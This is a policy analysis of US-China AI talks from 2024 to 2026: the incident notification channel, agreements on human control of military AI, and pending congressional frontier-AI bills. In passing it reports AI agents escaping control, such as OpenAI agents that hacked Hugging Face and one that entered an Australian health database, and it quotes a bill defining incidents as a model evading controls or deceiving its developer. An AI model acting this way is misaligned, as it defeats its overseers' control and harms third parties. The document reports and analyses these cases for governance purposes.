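The Geneva talks took place on May 14, 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one.

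Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Shanghai, describes the exchange as constructive and says it covered AI risks, global governance and "other respective concerns." Among those concerns, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. China also wanted AI governance to run mainly through the UN, while American diplomats were telling other governments that new UN bodies were premature. The two sides published separate accounts and no joint text.

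No second round followed. The Fudan commentary links this to the change of president, since Trump's government never put another meeting on the agenda. That can't be the whole explanation, because Biden had eight months left in office after the Geneva meeting. American officials had made clear before Geneva that they would not negotiate over export controls, which were China's main complaint, so Beijing probably saw little reason to meet again soon.

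Biden and Xi themselves got further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy for its own arsenal in 2022, so the new part was China's agreement. The statement does not cover AI that detects incoming missiles or recommends targets, and a president who relies on a faulty warning system could keep formal control and still make a disastrous decision. It also gives neither country a way to verify that the other is complying. Senator Menendez had asked Fick a year earlier how anyone would enforce such an agreement, and the question remained unanswered.

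### From Beijing to New York

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On the way home he told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails." Four days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

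Bessent was more specific than Trump, telling CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models." Terrorists and criminals are a convenient common enemy because neither government has to discuss its own military or spies, a point Fudan University also makes. Bessent insisted that China would discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead. He evidently saw the talks partly as a way to spread American standards, since he wanted to build American practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world."

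In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said the United States was nevertheless open to discussing "shared risks" with China. He expected the talks to cover both open models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. The talks would be of little use unless they covered both, because leading Chinese developers such as Moonshot release their models openly, while most of the strongest American models are closed.

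*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports this statement from Bessent and notes that the administration had flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down. In the same week, China's foreign ministry also pushed back against American companies' calls for a slower pace and warned of "fear-mongering," so a joint pause was never likely.

On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and his team at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York for about eight hours of talks, mostly about trade. Afterwards Bessent announced that the United States had proposed "a notification mechanism between the two countries." According to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), his reason was that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque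 to more transparency," as with any activity that crosses borders. Xinhua reported only that the officials had discussed issues related to AI.

### The Washington summit

On the morning of September 24, hours before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence where it was, and that this was "China's position also." He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning that Department of Justice prosecutors would deal with any harm. Xi, standing next to Trump later that day, said both countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control." In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) pointed out that speakers at the Security Council had used nearly the same words as Xi a day earlier, and that the contrast with Trump let Beijing look like the responsible party.

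Trump's claim about China was partly right. China had just rejected a slowdown, but it wanted more international cooperation on AI than Trump did.

The two governments nevertheless reached an agreement. The White House published the results late on September 25 in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The agreement establishes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, according to the passage quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and to use Trump's preferred name for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), China confirmed the channel, and both governments promised to speed up work on crisis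 communication between their militaries.

### Which dialogue was the first

News reports have described three different meetings or announcements as the start of US-China talks on AI, mostly because they shortened quotations. On September 24, China's commerce ministry announced that the countries had held their "first dialogue on AI," and some outlets repeated this without the rest of the sentence. The full sentence, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), refers to the first such dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, which was then in its eighth round.

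The Geneva talks in 2024 were the first government dialogue on AI between the two countries, and the New York talks in September 2026 were the first under Trump. The White House's promise of a "next" exchange suggests that it counts New York as the first session of a new series. Bessent was describing the same series on November 10 when he spoke of "establishing a new dialogue with China." Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) presented this as a launch.

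The talks have moved from diplomats to trade negotiators. Bessent and He meet often and can take a problem straight to their presidents, which the officials in Geneva could not easily do. But AI is now on the same agenda as tariffs and rare earths, so a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks as well. Washington had already suspended its technology memorandum with Britain, one of its closest allies, over trade.

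### Shenzhen

Bessent set out his aims for the next summit in a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command." He also warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide," as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

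On November 19, at a meeting of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said of AI that "we have to watch it." He called it "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would stifle the technology. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports the remarks at length. Xi again asked for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

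The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

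If Bessent's account is accurate, this goes well beyond Lima, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But he described the rule in two ways. Under the first, humans take part in every military decision. Under the second, no major operation should start without a human, so much depends on what counts as "major." The second version would also allow a general to order an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, which the first would rule out. Bessent mentioned other safeguards without describing them.

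### How a notification mechanism would work

The two governments have agreed to build an incident channel but have published almost nothing about how it would operate. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

| Part of the arrangement | Status in early December 2026 |
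|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September; Bessent spoke in November as if it was still being set up |
| A regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Agreed, according to Bessent |
| National security as the threshold for an alert | Proposed by Bessent in New York |
| Exchange of practices for testing models before release | Expected by Bessent |
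| A definition of an incident | Unknown |
| Who sends and receives alerts, and how fast | Unknown |
| What an alert must contain | Unknown |
| How either side would check an alert | Unknown |

**What counts as an incident.** Bessent described the trigger as a situation "that rises up to a national security level from AI," according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). An AI agent that shut down a power grid would clearly qualify. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a harder case. They did not attack China, and American officials could reasonably have decided that a break-in at a private company was not a national security matter, but Chinese officials would surely have wanted to know that American agents were operating out of control on the internet.

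A trigger based on the event, such as any escape of a frontier model from its test environment, would be easier to apply because officials often don't know how serious an escape is during the first few hours, when a warning is most useful. But each government would have to reveal more about its companies' failures, including many that turn out to be harmless. The United States and the Soviet Union chose a narrow trigger in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. That definition worked because both sides knew what a nuclear explosion was, but AI has no equally obvious threshold.

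Berkowitz mentions comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone." The real hotline, set up in 1963, carried written messages, which give each side time to translate and think. An AI alert would probably need to be written too. An engineer at a company, rather than a president, would usually be the first to notice something wrong, and would tell the government. A duty officer would then message a counterpart in Beijing, and technical staff on both sides would follow up.

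The AI channel could fail at several points. The American government may not learn of an incident if the company involved doesn't report it. Treasury negotiated the arrangement, but it is an unusual place for a desk that must respond to a runaway AI agent at any hour. Chinese officials may also not answer. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The promise to speed up work on military crisis communication may therefore matter as much as the AI channel.

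In a first alert, a government could state only that the incident was an accident and which systems were at risk. Details of the model's design or of an unrepaired flaw would help the other country's defenders but also its hackers, and each government would have to assume that the two groups share information.

When an attack uses an open model, the developer's government might know less about it than the victims do. The countries could agree that whoever detects such misuse first sends the alert.

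The United States might not find out if China withheld or falsified a report of an AI incident. Swedish monitors detected radioactivity from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted to an accident. An AI agent that escaped inside a Chinese laboratory but never reached an outside network would leave no comparable evidence, so the United States would learn of it only from spies, a whistleblower or China itself. It would have a better chance of detecting incidents that cross a border, because victims keep logs and security companies compare attacks.

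A false report may be more dangerous than no report at all. A government could launch a cyberattack and then use the channel to blame an out-of-control AI agent. The other government could test the claim by asking for the agent's activity records and checking whether the attack stopped when the agent was reportedly shut down. Neither test is conclusive, since a government can forge records and call off its own hackers. Officials would have to judge each alert partly by whether earlier ones had proved true, which is a good reason to start by using the channel for small incidents.

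### Contradiction or consistency

Roytburg saw the proposal as an early sign that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy "don't fully line up." At the General Assembly, Trump had rejected a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and two days later his Treasury secretary was working on a formal channel with China. Kratsios, however, wrote after the summit that the United States was "committed to diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence" but would not let dialogue turn into global governance, according to Stan.

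Kratsios has the better argument about the channel itself. The channel has no authority over either country. It can't inspect a laboratory or forbid a model, and Trump can stop using it at any time, so it involves none of the "centralized control" that the administration rejects. The diplomacy was also fairly public, since Bessent announced the American proposal to reporters and the White House published the result.

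The administration's behavior at the UN also fits his reading. In December 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly text demanding human control over nuclear command systems. Eleven months later, according to Bessent, Trump accepted human involvement in all kinds of major military action. American officials may have disliked details of the UN text, but the comparison suggests that they object less to the principle than to other governments holding them to it.

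Bessent's proposed channel with China is compatible with refusing a central authority, but it undercuts the argument that each country can manage AI at home. If the Department of Justice were a sufficient guardrail, the United States wouldn't need China to tell it about Chinese accidents, but American prosecutors can't investigate a laboratory in Hangzhou. Trump has also been inconsistent about guardrails. In May he talked about joint ones, and in September he said he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

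George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow." If Britain, India and the EU each wanted a similar channel, somebody would soon propose a common definition of an incident and a single place to send reports. That would come close to the global alert system that Amodei requested at the Security Council, and is presumably the sort of drift Kratsios had in mind. Exchanging methods for testing models could also lead to common standards, which the administration might accept if they were American.

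### The case that talks help Beijing

Skeptics of these talks in Washington worry first about chips. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. Fudan University openly connects the two issues, calling chips the most readily verifiable test of "both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. If China thinks this way, it can keep asking for better chips in exchange for better cooperation on safety, and an American president who wants a successful summit may be tempted to agree.

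The Beijing summit gave the skeptics some evidence. While Trump was there, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to each buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Secretary of State Rubio acknowledged that Trump had announced sales of certain chips to China, but added that the United States must keep its cutting-edge advantages. He said it would be "dumb" to sell such technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog it."

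A second worry is that talks would teach Chinese developers things they don't know. Before the summit, Kratsios's office had accused foreign actors, mostly based in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, or train their own models on the American models' answers. It would be strange to exchange testing practices with a competitor suspected of doing this. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks both warned in June about China eroding the American lead.

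The last objection is that talks could raise China's status. Wong and Fedasiuk wrote a week after the Beijing summit that China's diplomats were on an AI governance "offensive." They want the United States to take part in AI diplomacy, so they are warning about how to negotiate rather than opposing talks. The Fudan commentary suggests that China gained some prestige, because it interprets Bessent's remarks as the first public American admission that China is a peer in AI, although Bessent had said that China was "substantially behind."

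The chip objection has weakened since the summer. The Commerce Department tightened its rules three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that the best chip China could buy was still the H200, which he called second-tier. He also reported few Chinese orders for it. If Xi hoped to trade safety talks for chips, he had gained little by late November.

The risk of teaching Chinese developers too much depends on what the officials exchange. Advice on how to keep an agent inside its test environment would make Chinese models safer for Americans too, without making them much more capable. Detailed tests for biological weapons or hacking are riskier to share, because they show a developer which abilities to look for and perhaps how to improve them. The safety-institute network ran into the same problem among friendly governments and had not solved it by February 2026.

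Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, so the incident channel will again compete with trade for their attention.

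## Congress

The Trump administration did not need a vote in Congress to agree on an incident channel with China, found Pax Silica or stay in the safety-institute network. Congress can still influence such arrangements without a treaty vote, because it controls funding, can create agencies and give them orders, and can demand documents and testimony. On AI, it has used these powers mostly to shape American agencies and rarely to shape international ones.

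### Money and its conditions

Congress can weaken US membership in an international body by refusing to fund it. Laws from 1990 and 1994 forbid US funding of any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member. UNESCO did so in 2011, and the Obama administration, which wanted to remain a member, had to stop US contributions, which made up more than a fifth of the agency's budget. The United States lost its vote there in 2013. Congress could place a similar condition on funding for the UN scientific panel on AI by adding one sentence to a spending law.

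Spending laws also restrict contact with China. Since 2011, a clause in these laws named after Representative Frank Wolf has barred NASA and OSTP from using their funds to cooperate bilaterally with China. Exceptions require a later law or the agency's advance certification that no sensitive technology will leak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found in 2011 that OSTP had broken the rule by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict diplomacy in this way.

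The clause does not cover Treasury, which leads the AI talks with Beijing. Bessent probably leads them because he already ran the trade talks, but Kratsios's office would have found it harder to hold regular talks with Chinese officials.

Congress has also funded CAISI and, through the CHIPS Act, Pax Silica's customs platform. It passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, three years before the Pax Silica coalition was formed.

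### Orders to agencies

Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of a defense bill, over Trump's veto, on January 1, 2021. The act listed cooperation with strategic allies on AI research and assessment among the government's tasks. This gave later administrations some legal support for working with allied institutes, but it did not require them to join or create any particular body.

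CAISI was not established by statute when Commerce Secretary Lutnick changed its name and goals in 2025. If Congress required CAISI to test jointly with foreign institutes, a later secretary could not simply end that work, though it could still be done badly.

In the defense act that Biden signed in December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A month earlier, Biden and Xi had reached a similar agreement in Lima. In December 2025, Congress passed another defense act, with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The same month, the Trump administration voted against a UN text on human control of nuclear command, although American law already accepted the principle.

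### Reports and hearings

Since September 2023, the State Department has had to send Congress the texts of important non-binding instruments as well as binding agreements. A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could significantly affect American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing.

This duty matters for AI because nearly all US agreements on AI are non-binding. A single senior member of the minority could ask to see what Washington has promised Beijing about AI incidents. But the law exempts instruments that rest on military or intelligence authorities, and if an understanding is unwritten, there is no text to send. What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about military AI could be exempt or unwritten.

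Hearings have been Congress's most visible tool. The Senate heard Altman and Fick on international cooperation in 2023, but more recent hearings have concentrated on China and chips. In early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of its chips to China. Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The senators could ask him about CAISI as well as chips.

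### Few laws and many bills

Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills but passed very few. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), updated that December, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as of mid-September, eleven bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

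The bills below are the ones that matter most for international cooperation or for the debate about frontier models. None is law.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main aim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | Cantwell, Young | Authorize the US AISI and seek coalitions with like-minded governments | Passed committee, died in January 2025 |
| S. 5616 (2024) | Romney | Create an American office to review frontier models | Died in January 2025 |
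| Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act | Fine | Export American AI systems and standards | Introduced in January 2026 |
| Data center moratorium (S. 4214) | Sanders | Stop new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards | Introduced in March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte | Frontier oversight, plus research coalitions with allies | Discussion draft from June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Published safety plans, audits and incident reports | Introduced in July 2026, since revised by Trahan |
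| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban superintelligence and seek agreements to prevent it worldwide | Introduced in September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Government testing and safety standards | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced in December 2026 |

### Members who want an international agreement

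Senator Durbin and his colleagues did not endorse an international AI agency when Altman and Marcus proposed one to them in May 2023. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, has since gone further toward supporting one than any other member of Congress.

At the start of 2026, Sanders's concerns were mostly domestic. In a February speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he called AI and robotics the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history." In March he introduced the data center moratorium, which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

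The moratorium bill, as quoted in *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, would also restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws to protect workers and to protect people from AI's "existential risks." This is an attempt to spread safety rules without an international institution, by making them a condition of buying American chips. Many allies do not have such laws today. The United States arguably doesn't either, since the bill's premise is that Congress has not yet passed them.

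In late April Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation." Two of the speakers came from Beijing: Xue Lan, who teaches at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng had served on the UN advisory body whose proposals Biden's diplomats called premature in 2024.

Bessent criticized the event, writing that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and that the real danger was letting any other country set the global standard. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), a Washington Examiner commentary, reports both reactions and also suggests that Beijing was working through Sanders to block American data centers. Its evidence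 for that is weak. Sanders had proposed the moratorium a month before the event, and local residents had their own reasons to oppose data centers.

The critics' point about independence is more reasonable. Xue leads an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, and neither guest could easily have criticized Chinese policy in Washington. But an agreement with China would have to be acceptable to people like them, so a senator who wants one has good reason to hear their views. Within weeks, Bessent himself announced plans for an AI protocol with China. His position was still consistent, because he expected the United States to set the terms.

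Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, the day Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council. The bill would ban systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, as well as systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would also halt work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

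In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, Sanders and Casar also propose that the United States pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. No other bill in the table supports a worldwide agreement as clearly. The summary does not propose an international agency, though, and assigns monitoring of AI systems to the new American department.

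A worldwide ban would need a way to check compliance. Governments could roughly estimate the computing power used in a large training run by monitoring chips and data centers. They would find it much harder to agree on whether a model outperforms people at most tasks, since even friendly safety institutes got different scores for the same model.

The bill's foreign policy tools could also conflict. It would use chip controls to stop China from building superintelligence while asking China, which wants those controls loosened, to agree to a ban. Sanders could answer that the controls give Washington leverage, since it could offer to relax them in exchange for verified limits.

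Even if the bill passed, a president could choose to do little to carry out its international clause. Congress can declare that the United States seeks an agreement, but it cannot negotiate one or make a president negotiate seriously. The bill is also unlikely to pass. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it.

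### Members who want to work with allies

Cooperation with allies has had broader support, including from Republicans. In April 2024, Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with two other senators. The bill would have authorized the US AISI and required the Commerce and State departments and OSTP to seek coalitions with like-minded governments, partly to coordinate AI standards.

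The bill's sponsors wanted Congress to mandate roughly what the Biden administration was already doing through the safety-institute network. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. If it had become law, Lutnick could not have removed the institute's basic purposes in 2025 without Congress.

The House's bipartisan task force on AI, led by California representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was more cautious in its December 2024 report. Of its 89 recommendations, one supported international cooperation on military uses of AI and another defended the American approach to standards, in which industry leads and government takes part. Neither recommendation would require a new institution.

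Obernolte proposed allied cooperation again in June 2026 in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. According to LawAI, a group that studies AI law, section 411 would direct NIST and the Energy Department to lead efforts to form "alliances or coalitions" with allied governments for AI research. Because these partnerships would focus on research and be led by technical agencies, diplomats would have a smaller role than under the 2024 bill.

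The draft had backers from both parties, including the Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and his colleagues introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this part the draft's "frontier-oversight core". They evidently wanted to move oversight of developers first.

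Representative Randy Fine, a Florida Republican, wants closer ties with other countries mainly so that they will buy American AI. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6996* (2026), would promote exports of American AI systems, hardware "and standards globally." It would give the administration's export program statutory support. Foreign buyers would get American standards with the equipment, without having helped to write them.

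Republicans have also sponsored narrower kinds of cooperation. The August edition of Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill by Representative Vern Buchanan and Senator Tim Sheehy against AI impersonation fraud. The bill provides for cooperation with foreign police forces when criminals abroad harm people in the United States. This is not global governance, but it rests on the premise that American law alone can't deal with a crime that crosses borders.

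### Members who oppose foreign influence

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has been the most prominent opponent of foreign influence over American AI, and he focused first on Europe. In November 2024, the month the safety-institute network started work, he wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about foreign involvement in American AI policy and asked whether a British research organization should have registered as a foreign agent. Cruz was about to become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST.

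In September 2025 Cruz published a framework for AI legislation in which he opposed excessive foreign regulation of Americans. This position matches the order Lutnick had given CAISI three months earlier. Cruz also sought lighter regulation at home, introducing a bill that would let AI companies ask for exemptions from federal rules.

A government is entitled to know who pays its advisers, and foreign rules that no American voted for can impose costs on American companies. But Cruz's approach makes it hard to separate influence from expertise. A British researcher who has tested American models, for example, may know things a Senate committee needs to hear.

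The bipartisan House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party is concerned instead with China's efforts to obtain American AI technology. In April 2026 it held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge." The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, cited a $2.5 billion chip smuggling case that the Justice Department had announced the month before. "We cannot afford a future where Beijing dominates this technology," he said.

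The witnesses wanted stronger defenses against China. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute asked Congress to set security standards for frontier AI companies, create a task force to combat the copying of American models, and authorize and fund CAISI.

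Mahmood's last request shows that groups that otherwise disagree can both support the institute. Cantwell and Young wanted to put it into law partly so that it could work with allies, and Mahmood wanted to strengthen it so that it could study threats from China. A law authorizing CAISI could win votes from both sides, but it would not settle whether the center should share its findings with foreign governments, which members would probably fight over.

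Moolenaar's concern about Beijing is also compatible with some international cooperation, because smugglers can send chips through third countries and allies therefore have to enforce chip controls too. The argument at the hearing was against trusting China, and it has little bearing on a standards forum of democracies like the one Altman proposed at Evian.

### The FRONTIER Act

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier models. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable political change.

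Of the three, the FRONTIER Act has the most specific link to international standards. The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires safety plans from developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill. To be covered, developers must also have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years.

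Section 4 would require these developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must explain how the company uses "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods." The clause names no international body and does not require companies to follow any foreign rule. But if the safety-institute network's testing guide became widely accepted, a company would have to explain how its plan took account of it, which would give the guide some force in American law.

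The bill would also help with a problem in the planned channel to China, which is that the US government may never hear about an incident at an American company. The July text defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
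- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk

The US and Chinese governments have not published a definition of an incident, and this definition could serve as a starting point. It would cover the OpenAI agents that escaped in July, because it counts losing control of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Both governments might find it too broad for alerts to a rival, though, since reporting a theft of model weights would reveal a weakness that the other side could exploit.

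The bill's future is uncertain. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte sponsored it with five original cosponsors, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised it without him, although she says they are still talking. Her version sets no binding federal safety standards.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

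Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and followed it with a discussion draft. Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals in their current form. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, or how much a company puts into developing them.

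The sponsors have presented the act as a domestic law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions no treaty, foreign regulator or international body. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy said companies should show that they had "done their homework." Beyer came closest to an international aim when he called the outline a roadmap to a safer future "for the country and the world."

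One domestic provision would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If Congress made clear that this included foreign victims, other countries could seek damages in American courts, though they would not gain a say over the rules. Australia, for example, could sue after an incident like the one in which an OpenAI agent entered its health database.

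Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would largely formalize what the Trump administration already does. Licensed private organizations, instead of government staff, would carry out the checks. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and said Congress must not repeat its failure to regulate social media.

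MONITOR is the closest of the three to the licensing that Bengio requested at the Security Council, but the American government would issue the license, and foreign governments could decide for themselves whether to trust it.

### Why support for regulation at home is not support for a global body

These bills mostly show that more members want American rules for American companies, not that Congress is moving toward an international institution. In October 2026, Cantwell, who sponsored the coalition bill in 2024, published six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a guide for legislation and executive action.

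In an earlier case, Utah Republican Mitt Romney and three colleagues, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a framework in April 2024 for extreme risks from AI, such as its use in biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks. They considered several locations for an oversight office, all within the American government. The bill that followed in December, S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, according to its text. Romney took the danger as seriously as most supporters of a global agency do, but he still chose an American regulator. He retired weeks later, and the bill expired at the end of that Congress.

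The administration also treats domestic oversight of AI separately from global regulation. Its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, Hashim and colleagues report. The administration still rejects "globalist" regulation abroad, and members of Congress can likewise support stricter oversight at home while opposing global regulation.

Domestic law could still make an international agreement more practical. The IAEA relies on each country to keep its own accounts of nuclear material, which inspectors check. AI has no equivalent yet. The United States cannot credibly promise to report escaped agents or limit large training runs unless it can find out about them and compel companies to act. The SAFE AI draft's evaluators inside AI companies would give it much of that ability. Sanders, Jacobs and Schiff could therefore support many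 of the same domestic powers while disagreeing about how to use them internationally.

National rules could also make international ones less likely. Once Congress has created a regulator, members may feel that they have dealt with the problem and see less need for help from other governments. Companies that had just adapted to American rules might also resist a second set. It is hard to guess whether national rules would do more to help or hinder international ones. American nuclear policy is consistent with either outcome, since Congress created a domestic atomic energy agency in 1946 and the United States helped found the IAEA eleven years later.

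### What the 2026 elections change

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January 2027. Every bill in the table that is still pending will expire when the current Congress ends, so Sanders, Schiff, Trahan and the sponsors of the SAFE AI draft will have to start again. They could reintroduce the same texts on the first day of the new Congress.

Committee control will matter more, because Democratic chairs will decide which bills get a hearing. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is the natural successor. The new House will also have to decide whether to renew the select committee on China, which each new House must set up again. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings on Nvidia's chips.

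Democrats will not be able to take the United States into an international AI agency. They have far fewer than the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty, and Trump would have to negotiate and ratify one. He can also veto ordinary bills, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers. Democrats are also divided. Sanders wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, while the Democrats who support the Great American AI Act draft want audits and research with allies.

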